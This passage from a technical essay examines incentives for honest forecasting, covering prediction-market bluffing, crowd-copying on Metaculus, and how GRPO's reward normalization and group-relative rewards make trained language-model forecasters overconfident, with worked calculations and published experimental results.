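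Many real questions fit neither case neatly, because a forecasting team usually has both noisy measurements of the outcome and partial views of its causes. *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) draws this distinction. Two laboratories testing the same batch of goods have measurements, which are often independent given the truth. Two analysts of an election who each know how one region will vote have partial views of its causes, and their information is more like the coins.

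The scoring rule also affects whether prompt honesty is optimal. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, analyses forecasts of a quantity when the forecasters' signals follow a normal distribution. Under the log score, prompt honesty is optimal if the signals are weakly correlated but not if they are strongly correlated. Under the Brier score, it is never optimal for someone who forecasts repeatedly. This is a concern because many platforms and training set-ups use the Brier score, though Ban's result doesn't cover yes/no questions like the one with the two indicators.

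It is less clear whether real traders behave like Alice. Chen and colleagues describe the results of experiments and field studies on price manipulation as mixed, and those studies looked at ordinary markets, where traders trade with one another and no sponsor pays for improvements to the forecast.

### Discounting later trades

Chen and colleagues' paper combines two lines of earlier work, one of them by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami. It proposes to reduce bluffing with an earliness weight. Trade number i pays

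δ^(i − 1) × [S(p, x) − S(r, x)],

where δ is between 0 and 1. Like other preset weights, the discount doesn't change the best report for someone who trades once, but it makes Alice's second visit less valuable. The table applies it to the coin game, where full honesty is worth 0.216 to her. The last column again assumes that she must open either honestly or as if she had heads.

| δ | Alice's profit from waiting | Share of tails on which she bluffs |
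|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 0.347 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.222 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.4% |

Bluffing never disappears entirely in this game, because if Bob trusted Alice completely, she could still make an infinite gain by misleading him. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that is weaker than honesty but still useful. With two traders whose signals are independent, the expected gap between the forecast and the fully informed probability shrinks exponentially in every equilibrium.

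The guaranteed speed can be low. Suppose the discount is 0.8 for each pair of trades, as in the proof, and the profits the traders could earn separately never add up to less than half of what they could earn together. The gap is then guaranteed to halve about every 21 trades, but after the first 21, a trade earns roughly a tenth of what it would have at the start. These shrinking profits are also the main drawback of the discount. Chen and colleagues assume that everyone has their evidence from the beginning, but on a real question important news can arrive late, and a trader who has it would earn little by reporting it.

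Ban objects that this discount reduces bluffing without preventing it, and proposes weighting each forecast's score by the date of that forecast. The two scores in the subtraction then carry different weights, whereas the original discount applies one weight to their difference. In the normal and lognormal cases that Ban analyses, a steep enough discount of this kind restores the incentive to report honestly and promptly, unless the signals are perfectly correlated.

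### Copying the crowd

On a platform that scores each forecaster separately, forecasters can use the crowd's forecast without doing any work of their own. Metaculus (2022) describes the problem this caused under its older exponential prize rule. A bot that always copied the community median added nothing to the forecast, yet its Relative score was exactly zero, which was better than most people's. In the Trade Signal Tournament, such a bot would have finished first and won about 15% of the prize pool. If its owner had shared it and ten copies had entered, together they would have won about 64%.

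This is why Metaculus introduced the hidden period in November 2021. In its worked example, a bot that copies the median wins $68 of a $1,000 pool when the median is hidden for half the time, and nothing if only forecasts made during the hidden period count towards coverage. Another bot could enter 50% while the median was hidden and copy it afterwards. Metaculus estimated from two past tournaments that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's life would have put that bot in the bottom half of the rankings. Hiding the median throughout would reward independent skill even better, but Metaculus also wants to publish forecasts that people can use.

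For someone who knows nothing else about a question, the crowd's forecast may be the most honest answer available, so copying it isn't necessarily a misreport. But copying can harm the crowd's forecast. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who copy the median on hundreds of questions seldom return to update, so the average responds more slowly to news. If ten forecasters are at 40% and five of them move to 80%, their average rises to 60%. If the average also includes ten old copies at 40%, it rises only to 50%.

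### Why prizes discourage sharing

A relative score discourages forecasters from sharing good evidence in comments. Suppose one forecaster has evidence that supports 90% and everyone else is at 70%. The forecaster expects to beat the others by 0.04 on the Brier scale, but loses that whole advantage if a comment persuades them. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who began commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that it was better not to share.

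They also found that nine of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus had commented on between 0.7% and 21% of the questions they forecast, and the tenth on 60%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people would comment if there were nothing to win, since writing comments takes work. Forecasters also have reasons to share their thinking, such as having readers point out mistakes. Withholding comments doesn't always hide information, because when someone with a strong record enters 100% without explanation, others can guess that they know something.

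Publishing false information is equivalent to Alice's bluff. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 poll, apparently fake, that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a share in Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was worthless could have bought shares at the low price. The firm behind the poll denied trying to move the market, and a political scientist who investigated thought trolling was probably the main motive.

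One remedy is to give forecasters a stake in the group's accuracy. Ban considers paying everyone the score of the final forecast. This makes honesty optimal, but it gives nobody a reason to report quickly and pays people who contribute nothing. Sempere and Lawsen suggest adding the crowd's score to the forecaster's own. They note that this works only if forecasters are paid this sum directly, because the incentive to share information vanishes once they compete for a fixed pool. The sponsor therefore can't set the budget in advance.

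Their rule also has a flaw they don't mention. If the crowd's forecast is a simple average, a forecaster can improve it by exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster believes 80%, nine others report 60%, and the forecaster's own Brier score counts equally with the crowd's. The best report is about 82%. With only one other forecaster, also reporting 60%, it is 84%.

### Reputation and rank

Professional forecasters often care more about their careers than about any score. Stock-market analysts, for example, publish earnings forecasts that their colleagues can see, and revise them several times before a company reports. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2006) distinguishes two motives that push such forecasts in opposite directions.

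The first is to look well informed. Suppose the consensus is that an economy will grow by 2%, an analyst's private data indicate 4%, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 3%. Clients who take it at face value will infer that the data indicated 4%, and will later judge the analyst by how close that figure was to actual growth. But the analyst expects growth of 3%, and so would like clients to think the data indicated 3%. A forecast of 2.5% achieves this. Once clients expect such shading, it no longer fools them. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasts in equilibrium are vaguer but not biased towards the consensus.

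The second motive is to win a contest. As in other winner-take-all contests, this spreads the forecasts out too much.

Reputation can involve either motive. Sempere and Lawsen warn that the fame of finishing first may outweigh any prize money, and that forecasters who enter many competitions can publicise only their best results. Seeking this kind of fame is a contest motive, and paying prizes by lottery wouldn't remove it. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, although the organiser might then have to offer more money.

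### Three copies of one model

Goel and colleagues ran a small test of how AI agents respond to one another in FutureSim. Three copies of the language model DeepSeek V3.2 forecast the same questions. From the second day, each could see the average of all three agents' latest forecasts from the day before. Goel and colleagues told the agents in the prompt that they were competing and would receive a peer score. Over the simulation, the agents' forecasts moved towards the visible average, whereas the forecasts of copies that ran separately drifted apart.

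Goel and colleagues find this surprising because they see the peer score as an incentive to submit distinct and informative forecasts. But a peer score rewards being different only when the difference makes a forecast more accurate. An average of several noisy forecasts is usually more accurate than the typical one, so an agent that moves towards the average may be using the evidence well. The prompt did give the agents one reason not to copy the average, because it stated that they had to beat it. Copying would earn nothing under that standard, which is stricter than the actual formula.

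The average also included each agent's own previous forecast, and copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. Agreement among them is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Suppose three agents report 50%, 70% and 90%, and each moves halfway to the average every day. After two days they report 65%, 70% and 75%, even though none of them has received new information about the event.

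In this experiment with three copies of one model, telling the agents about a peer score wasn't enough to keep their forecasts apart. The experiment can't establish why they converged, because the shared run changed the prompt, the stated score and the visible information at once. The competing agents seemed more accurate even at the start, before they could see any average, and Goel and colleagues suggest that being told about the competition may have been the cause. A run with the same prompt and a hidden average would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of seeing the average. The agents also hadn't been trained on the peer score, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a model would learn from it as a reward.

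## How group-relative training changes the reported probability

The agents in FutureSim knew about their peer score only from the prompt, but training can build a peer score into the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Levy used, compares each rollout's reward with those of other attempts by the same model at the same question. With this comparison alone, the honest probability is still the best report. But the usual version of GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can make a strictly proper score reward exaggeration.

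### GRPO on one question

For a single forecasting question, GRPO works as follows.

1. The policy answers the question G times. Each rollout contains some reasoning, perhaps some searches, and a final probability.
2. The developer scores every probability against the outcome, which is the same for all G rollouts.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. This step is mean-centring.
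4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This step is standard-deviation normalization. Developers usually add a tiny constant to the divisor in case all the rewards are equal.
5. It uses the results as advantages to update the model. A limit called clipping stops any one update from going too far.

Everything in a rollout gets the same credit in the last step. If a forecast of 90% has a positive advantage, training makes that number more likely, along with the searches and reasoning that led to it. Turtel and colleagues used groups of 4 rollouts, and Ye and colleagues used groups of 16.

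### The peer score within a group

Mean-centring gives each rollout an advantage equal to its peer score within the group multiplied by (G − 1)/G. A related algorithm, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), uses the peer score itself as the advantage.

Both versions keep the honest report as the target, as long as each rollout's reward depends only on its own answer. For a given question and outcome, the policy samples its rollouts independently, so the other rollouts' rewards are unrelated to this one's answer. Subtracting their average therefore changes the reward for every possible answer by the same amount. Training can't make all the answers more probable at once, because their probabilities must add up to one, so on average the shared change has no effect. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, trace this argument to classical work on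 reinforcement learning. The argument fails for rewards that depend on the other rollouts by design.

Replacing a Brier reward with a peer score among rollouts changes training very little. The mean-centred advantages grow by a factor of G/(G − 1), which cancels out if the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation. The practical difference is that a chart of the average reward would stay flat however much the model improved, because peer scores within a group always average zero. The developer has to track the raw score to monitor progress.

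### Dividing by the spread

For mathematics problems, dividing by the group's standard deviation mainly changes which problems count most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses right-or-wrong rewards in large groups. Training maximizes the success rate p with mean-centring alone, and 2 arcsin √p when the division is added. Both are highest when the model solves every problem, but with the division, a one-percentage-point improvement counts about five times as much on a problem the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

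In forecasting, dividing by the standard deviation does more harm because the spread of rewards for the same forecasts can depend on the outcome. For example, the earlier group of four rollouts reports 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, with the negative Brier score as the reward. If the event happens, they earn between −0.16 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.057. If it doesn't, they earn between −0.81 and −0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.168. The division therefore enlarges the advantages about 18 times if the event happens, but only about 6 times if it doesn't.

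The table gives the normalized advantages and their average if such events happen 80% of the time. The last column gives the average with mean-centring alone.

| Report | Normalized, if the event happens | Normalized, if it does not | Normalized, average | Mean-centred only, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.50 | +1.28 | −0.94 | −0.025 |
| 70% | −0.26 | +0.51 | −0.11 | +0.005 |
| 80% | +0.62 | −0.39 | +0.42 | +0.015 |
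| 90% | +1.14 | −1.40 | +0.64 | +0.005 |

Training favours the honest report of 80% with mean-centring alone, but favours 90% once the division is added. Before the division, the 90% forecast loses 0.235 if the event doesn't happen and gains only 0.065 if it does. After the division, the loss is only slightly larger than the gain, so the gain outweighs it by coming four times as often. Turtel and colleagues give this as a reason for dropping the division, because a model learns calibration from rare, heavy penalties for confident mistakes, and the division makes those penalties smaller relative to the gains.

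### Two rollouts

The effect is most extreme in a group of two. If the rewards are r₁ and r₂, then

average = (r₁ + r₂)/2 and standard deviation = |r₁ − r₂|/2.

Each reward also differs from the average by |r₁ − r₂|/2. The better rollout therefore gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, unless the two rewards are equal. As Gao and colleagues point out, only the sign of r₁ − r₂ survives. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.71 instead but has the same effect.)

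Under any strictly proper score for a yes/no question, the higher report earns more if the event happens and the lower report earns more if it doesn't. If the event has probability q, the higher report's average advantage is

q × (+1) + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1.

The higher report's average advantage is positive whenever q is above one half, even if both reports are too high. Suppose the evidence supports 60% and the two rollouts report 60% and 99%. With mean-centring alone, the Brier reward gives the 99% report an average advantage of −0.076. After the division, its average advantage is +0.2. Training therefore pushes reports towards 1 when q is above one half and towards 0 when q is below it. The incentive is the same as in the earlier winner-take-all contest between two forecasters, except that one model produces both reports.

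The division also magnifies tiny differences. If the evidence supports 80% and the rollouts report 80% and 81%, the honest report's Brier reward is higher by only 0.0001 on average, but after the division the 81% report has an average advantage of +0.6.

### The target in a large group

With more rollouts, the size of the differences matters again, but the division still shifts the target. Ye and colleagues work out what happens as the group becomes very large. If the evidence gives outcome k a probability of q(k), training behaves for the moment as if the honest report were

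q̃(k) = [q(k)/(σ(k) + ε)] / Σ [q(j)/(σ(j) + ε)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes j. Here σ(k) is the standard deviation of the scores that the policy's reports would earn if outcome k occurred, and ε is the small constant in the divisor. The division therefore acts as an outcome-dependent weight of 1/(σ(k) + ε), and it leaves the honest report optimal only if the spread is the same under every outcome. In a large group divided evenly among reports of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the target for an event with an 80% chance would be 92%.

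The target changes as the policy's own reports change. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) simulated groups of 1,000 rollouts for an event with a 70% chance, using the log score. When the policy spread its reports evenly from 1% to 99%, the advantages were almost undistorted. When the reports clustered around 70%, dividing by the group's standard deviation favoured overconfident reports, and this effect was stronger when they clustered near 99%. Ye and colleagues' formula gives targets of 70%, about 82% and about 99% for these three policies.

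A short calculation explains why the target keeps moving. Suppose the policy's reports all lie close to m. Under the Brier score, a small change in the report changes the score at a rate of 2(1 − m) if the event happens and 2m if it doesn't. The spread of rewards is therefore m/(1 − m) times as large when the event doesn't happen. The log score has different rates, 1/m and 1/(1 − m), but the same ratio, as does every other smooth, strictly proper score for yes/no questions. If ε is negligible, the formula becomes

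target odds = honest odds × current odds.

For an event with an 80% chance, the honest odds are 4 to 1. If the policy also reports 80%, the target is 16 to 1, or 94%. Once the reports reach 94%, the target becomes 64 to 1, or 98.5%. This continues until the reports reach the top of the scale, and the same happens for any event whose chance is above one half. Bereket and Leskovec expected other strictly proper scores to cause the same overconfidence but left a formal analysis for later. The calculation supports their expectation for yes/no questions on which the rollouts nearly agree.

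Ye and colleagues emphasize that the distortion isn't always overconfidence. They prove that the division makes the target more extreme if the likelier outcomes have smaller reward spreads, but otherwise it can flatten the forecast or move probability between options. Suppose the evidence supports 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. Half of a large group of rollouts reports 70%, 10% and 20%, and the other half reports 30%, 50% and 20%. The two halves disagree about A and B but agree about C, so their Brier rewards differ least if C occurs. After the division, the target is 33% for A, 13% for B and 53% for C, so for the moment training favours C, the least likely option.

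### Simulated categories and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec tested the division on two tasks, using the log score as the reward in both. In the first, they simulated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories and gave each category a true rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0% and 100%. Their model did no reasoning and only learned which percentage from 1% to 99% to report for each category.

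The second task used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and data from experiments that used CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time. Qwen3-4B had to give the probability that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Bereket and Leskovec selected equal numbers of strong and weak effects, trained with groups of four rollouts, and tested the model on genes left out of training.

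The experiment compared GRPO with and without the division, RLOO, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the answer was yes. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Accuracy, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
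|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, the forecaster trained with GRPO learned to report 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. This explains the size of the error. True rates above one half average about 75%, so a report of 99% is about 24 points too high on average, and for rates below one half, a report of 1% is too low by the same amount.

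Accuracy hardly changed because exaggeration doesn't move a forecast across 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The models did rank questions slightly less well, since a model that reports only 1% or 99% can't distinguish a 60% category from a 95% one. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, the calibrated models gave a "yes" question a higher probability than a "no" question 82% of the time, compared with 75% for models trained with GRPO (counting ties as half).

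Clipping did not cause GRPO's miscalibration in the simulation. The calibration error was 0.239 with either one or ten updates per batch of rollouts, under both a loose and a very strict clipping limit. Without the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the error never exceeded 0.005.

The gene experiment may overstate the harm a careful developer would see. Bereket and Leskovec chose the saved version of each calibrated model that had the best reward on validation data. For GRPO, they used a version from the same point in training, although its validation reward had begun to fall early on, because they wanted to see how the model would end up. A developer who watched the validation reward would have stopped sooner. The simulation tests the mechanism more cleanly because its true probabilities are known and its model has nothing else to learn.

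### A forecasting agent with and without the division

Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison on news events with their search agent, AlphaBet. They trained it with the Brier reward and with the log reward, each with and without the division, and kept everything else the same. After 39 training steps, they tested all four versions on 3,188 forecasts. As before, AlphaBet's Brier scores are summed over all options.

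| Training | Brier score | Log score | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, with the division | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier reward, without it | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log reward, with the division | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log reward, without it | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model's Brier score on these events was 0.731, so the agent trained with the division did worse than the untrained model. Under both rewards, the division also worsened the score that the agent wasn't trained on.

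Unusable answers explain part of the gap under the Brier reward, because each one receives the worst possible score. Leaving them out shrinks that gap from 0.090 to about 0.04, but the gap under the log reward stays at about 0.09. Ye and colleagues also compared each pair on only the forecasts for which both versions gave a usable answer, and the division still significantly worsened both scores. It made no significant difference to how often the option rated most likely was correct. The division mostly harmed calibration, and in these runs it did make the models overconfident.

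The formula only approximates this experiment. It assumes that every rollout in a group has read the same evidence, but AlphaBet's rollouts run their own searches and can find different articles, so some of the spread in their rewards reflects what they found as well as how boldly they reported it. The formula also leaves out penalties for badly formatted answers, which add to the spread that the algorithm divides by. The results still match its prediction for yes/no questions, and they agree with what Turtel and colleagues saw in 2025. When Turtel and colleagues trained with the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

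In one case, Turtel and colleagues' model estimated the probability that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Its output described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero" and gave a probability of 0.000. This mechanism doesn't explain why Levy's outcome-trained models answered 50% to every question despite the division.

### Five proper scores as rewards

Removing the division preserves the target of a strictly proper score, but such scores can still differ in how well they train a model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, from August 2026, compares five of them. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on each score for 200 steps, with eight rollouts per question and mean-centring alone. They tested each trained model on 965 yes/no questions, with five forecasts per question.

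Two of the scores come from the beta family, in which a designer can choose the range of probabilities where errors are penalized most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%. The Brier penalty in the table is a single squared error, not the sum over both outcomes. Lower values are better for both measures of error.

| Reward | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Average length of answer (tokens) |
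|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 663 |

All five rewards improved the model's forecasts. Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because it gives a model little incentive to get low probabilities right. On average, it penalizes reporting 55% when the evidence supports 45% about 300 times as heavily as reporting 15% when the evidence supports 5%, while the Brier score penalizes both errors equally. Low probabilities mattered a great deal because only 27% of the training questions resolved yes.

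The differences among the other four are too small to tell which is best from one training run each. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the average Brier penalty was 0.1651 with the log reward and 0.1662 with the Brier reward, reversing the original order. The log reward again gave better calibration on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066, but its worst run was slightly less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

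The two rewards produced different kinds of error. In a statistical model that separates bias, information and noise, forecasts from Brier-trained models contained more information about the outcomes, while those from log-trained models were less biased and less noisy. This pattern held across the three seeds. It may matter to someone who plans to combine several forecasts from one model, since combining them removes some of the noise. In the original runs, taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's penalty from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

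The comparison used the same settings for every reward, but a setting that suits one score may be too cautious or too aggressive for another. The models also wrote answers of very different lengths, so they received different amounts of computation. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score's shape from these side effects.

### Other training choices

Many GRPO set-ups also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model. The August comparison left this out because training then has to balance forecast quality against similarity to the reference model. A small penalty needn't do much harm, though. Bereket and Leskovec used one in the gene experiment, and the models they trained without the division were still well calibrated.

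A proper reward can also teach false certainty if a model sees the same question repeatedly, because once the model remembers that an event happened, it scores best by reporting 100%. Turtel and colleagues found that repeated passes through the questions led to severe overfitting, so they showed the model each question once, in chronological order. But repetition isn't always harmful. Chandak and colleagues made five passes through about 54,000 questions, and Bereket and Leskovec used models from the fifteenth pass, and both improved calibration on new questions. Chandak and colleagues also found no notable difference between chronological and random order.

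Even without the division, some answers from Turtel and colleagues' model switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. They added penalties for both, and for answers that gave no explanation. These penalties don't depend on the outcome or the stated probability, so they leave the best report unchanged. In a later run with these penalties and a larger training set, 13.1% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline and doesn't divide by the spread. Among the models they trained on the original 10,000 questions, the ReMax model had the best accuracy and calibration.

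### Answering "Unknown"

Chandak and colleagues found a different problem with open-ended questions, where the model must name an answer and state its confidence. Their Brier-based reward gives zero for no confidence and very little for an honest guess on a hard question. When they trained the model on this reward alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding a point for a correct answer cut this to about 4%. The combined reward also made the model more accurate, and its Brier-based score was equally good.

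Rewarding only correct answers had the opposite problem. Accuracy improved, but the Brier-based score fell below zero, so the model would have scored better by always stating zero confidence. These comparisons used a validation set of 207 questions, but the gap between 40% and 4% is too large to result from the small sample.

Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence is an honest report, since the model is right to have no confidence in that answer, but training barely rewards finding a better one. Suppose seven rollouts in a group of eight answer "Unknown" with zero confidence, and the eighth names an answer that has a 5% chance of being correct and honestly states 5%. The eighth scores 0.0975 if it is right and −0.0025 if it is wrong, so its average advantage after mean-centring is only +0.002. If all eight answer "Unknown", every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

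Dividing by the group's spread would turn this weak encouragement into a strong deterrent. When only one rollout's reward differs from the rest, its advantage after the division is √7, or about 2.65, if the reward is higher and −2.65 if it is lower, however small the difference. The honest guess is wrong 95% of the time, so its average advantage would be −2.4. Adding a point for a correct answer raises the guess's average advantage to +0.046 under mean-centring alone, but it wouldn't help with the division, because the guess's reward would still be the only one to differ and its average advantage would stay at −2.4. Chandak and colleagues trained without the division, so it can't have caused the "Unknown" answers in their experiment.

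## Training a model to beat its rivals

GRPO with mean-centring alone compares rollouts with one another but still trains towards the honest report, because each rollout's reward depends only on its own answer. Developers can also make the reward depend on the rivals, for example by basing it on rank, the share of rivals beaten or the best score in a group. On ordinary questions, these rewards either change nothing or distort the forecast. The case for competition is stronger when a forecast can change the event it describes.

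### Rank and win rate

A rollout's win rate is the share of its groupmates that it beats. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 60%, and four rollouts report 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The table gives each report's average reward under the negative Brier score, under a win-rate reward, and under a reward of 1 for the best rollout and 0 for the others.

| Report | Negative Brier score | Win rate | Best rollout only |
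|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.25 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The 90% report has the worst Brier score but the best win rate. The honest report never comes first, because one of the adjacent reports always scores better. Rewarding rank has the same effect if each place gained is worth the same amount, because the reward is then the win rate on a different scale.

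If F(p) is the share of rivals reporting less than p, and no two reports are equal, the expected win rate is

qF(p) + (1 − q)(1 − F(p)) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)F(p).

This rises with p whenever q is above one half, so the reward pushes reports towards 100%, just as dividing by the spread does with two rollouts. The formula still holds if the rivals are other models instead of copies of the same one. Comparing total scores over many questions would weaken the distortion, as in a long contest between equals, but the developer would then have only a single win or loss to use as the reward for hundreds of answers.

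### The best of several forecasts

Another option is to reward a pair of forecasts with the better of their two scores. A pair of 0% and 100% then always gets a perfect score, because one of the two is always right, and no other pair does. But this pair is best whether the event has a 1% chance or a 99% chance, so it gives no information about how likely the event is.

A model that samples its two rollouts independently can't arrange for them to disagree. It can only spread its answers out. For an event with probability q, the average best score is highest when the odds that a rollout reports less than p are

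[p/(1 − p)] ÷ [q/(1 − q)].

This holds for the Brier and log scores and for any other smooth, strictly proper score. With two rollouts and an event that has an 80% chance, 31% of the answers are above 90% and 20% are below 50%. The better of two such answers has an average Brier penalty of 0.116, compared with 0.16 if both rollouts report 80%. The answers are further apart in larger groups. With 16 rollouts, 44% of the answers are below 10% and 49% are above 90%.

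The median of this spread is still 80%, so a user could recover the probability, but only by sampling the model many times. Best-of-K rewards make more sense in mathematics, where a checker can pick out the correct answer from several attempts. Someone who needs a forecast has to act before anyone knows which attempt was closest.

### What GRPO does with a group reward

A best-of-K reward also works poorly with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. If every rollout receives the group's best score, these differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

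This is one case of a general identity that Gao and colleagues proved in November 2026. It splits the effect of an answer y into two parts. Own(y) is the reward that the answer can expect for itself, and ext(y) is the total reward that its K − 1 groupmates can expect, given that answer. On average, training favours answers with a high value of

own(y) + α × ext(y).

To maximise the group's total reward, a developer needs α = 1. With a baseline that doesn't depend on the group, α is 0. With mean-centred GRPO, α is −1/(K − 1), because an answer that raises its groupmates' rewards also raises the average that the algorithm subtracts from its own reward. GRPO therefore trains the model to make each rollout beat the others in a zero-sum contest. When each reward depends only on the rollout's own answer, ext(y) is the same for every answer and the identity reduces to the harmless case.

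Gao and colleagues show the damage with rewards meant to keep a model's answers varied. Suppose a developer wants a model to pick among four options in fixed proportions. The reward for an answer is twice its target share, t(y), minus the share of groupmates that gave the same answer. If the model gives that answer with probability π(y), then

own(y) + α × ext(y) = 2t(y) − (1 + α)π(y), plus a constant.

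With two rollouts, α is −1 and the penalty for repeating a groupmate's answer disappears. The model then does best by always giving the most common answer. Gao and colleagues calculated where training ends for targets of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%.

| Training method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |
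| Baseline from outside the group | 63.3% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |

Team-GRPO is their correction. It credits each rollout with the change it makes to the group's average reward, which restores α = 1.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the target was that country's distribution of answers. After 200 training steps, they tested it on 510 new questions. The table gives the squared error between the model's distribution of answers and the real one. Before this training, the model's error was 0.197.

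| Training method | 2 rollouts | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two rollouts, GRPO more than doubled the error, from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO cut it to 0.08. After GRPO training, at least 90% of the model's answers agreed with one another on 97% of test items, up from 17% before training. Dividing by the spread made little difference, giving an error of 0.508. A baseline from outside the group gave an error of 0.131, between those of the two methods, as the identity predicts.

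This was not a forecasting task, because the model chose an option instead of stating a probability, and the correct distribution was known in advance. But the identity applies to any reward that treats groupmates alike, so we can work out its consequences for forecasters, although nobody appears to have tested them.

If a developer adds the Brier score of the group's average forecast to each rollout's own score, as Sempere and Lawsen suggest doing for people, mean-centring removes the addition because every rollout receives the same amount. The model then trains only on each rollout's own score. Team-GRPO would restore the group term, but it would also restore the incentive to exaggerate in order to move the average.

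Peer scores and win rates, by contrast, add up to a fixed total whatever the group does. GRPO can still train on them, but Team-GRPO would get no training signal from them, because no answer can raise the total. Team-GRPO, which was designed for cooperation, is therefore unsuitable for a developer who wants rollouts to compete.

### What developers have trained on

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained forecasters on ranks. They had models write pairs of forecasts for the same question, ranked each pair by which was closer to the outcome, and then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair. This raised the prediction accuracy of two 14-billion-parameter models by 7% to 10% over both the original models and versions trained on randomly labelled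 pairs. The comparison with random labels shows that the models learned something from the ranking beyond what they gained from practice on their own writing.

The ranking still discards how much better one forecast was. If an event has a 60% chance, a 90% forecast beats a 60% forecast six times in ten. DPO has a setting, β, that controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. If the original model gives these two forecasts equally often, the ideal DPO solution makes the 90% forecast 1.5^(1/β) times as common as the 60% one, which is about 2 times when β is 0.5 and about 58 times when it is 0.1. This calculation is an inference from the method, and it leaves out that a model can also learn from the pairs which arguments lead to the right side of 50%. That benefit could outweigh some exaggeration.

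Other published training runs reward each forecast without comparing it with a rival's, including those by Ye and colleagues and Levy and the five-score comparison in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions with GRPO and a Brier reward. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout. On 265 questions it scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but the gap is too small to establish which forecasts better. That comparison was made after training and was not part of the reward.

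*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* also trains with absolute rewards, based on rubrics, and uses a score relative to the market only for evaluation. Its best agent scored −0.012, slightly worse than the market. The proper-score, outcome and market-price rewards that Xu et al. survey are absolute too. No published training run appears to reward a forecaster for its place in a contest or for its peer score against different models.

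On ordinary questions developers lose nothing by this, since competition doesn't improve the best report.

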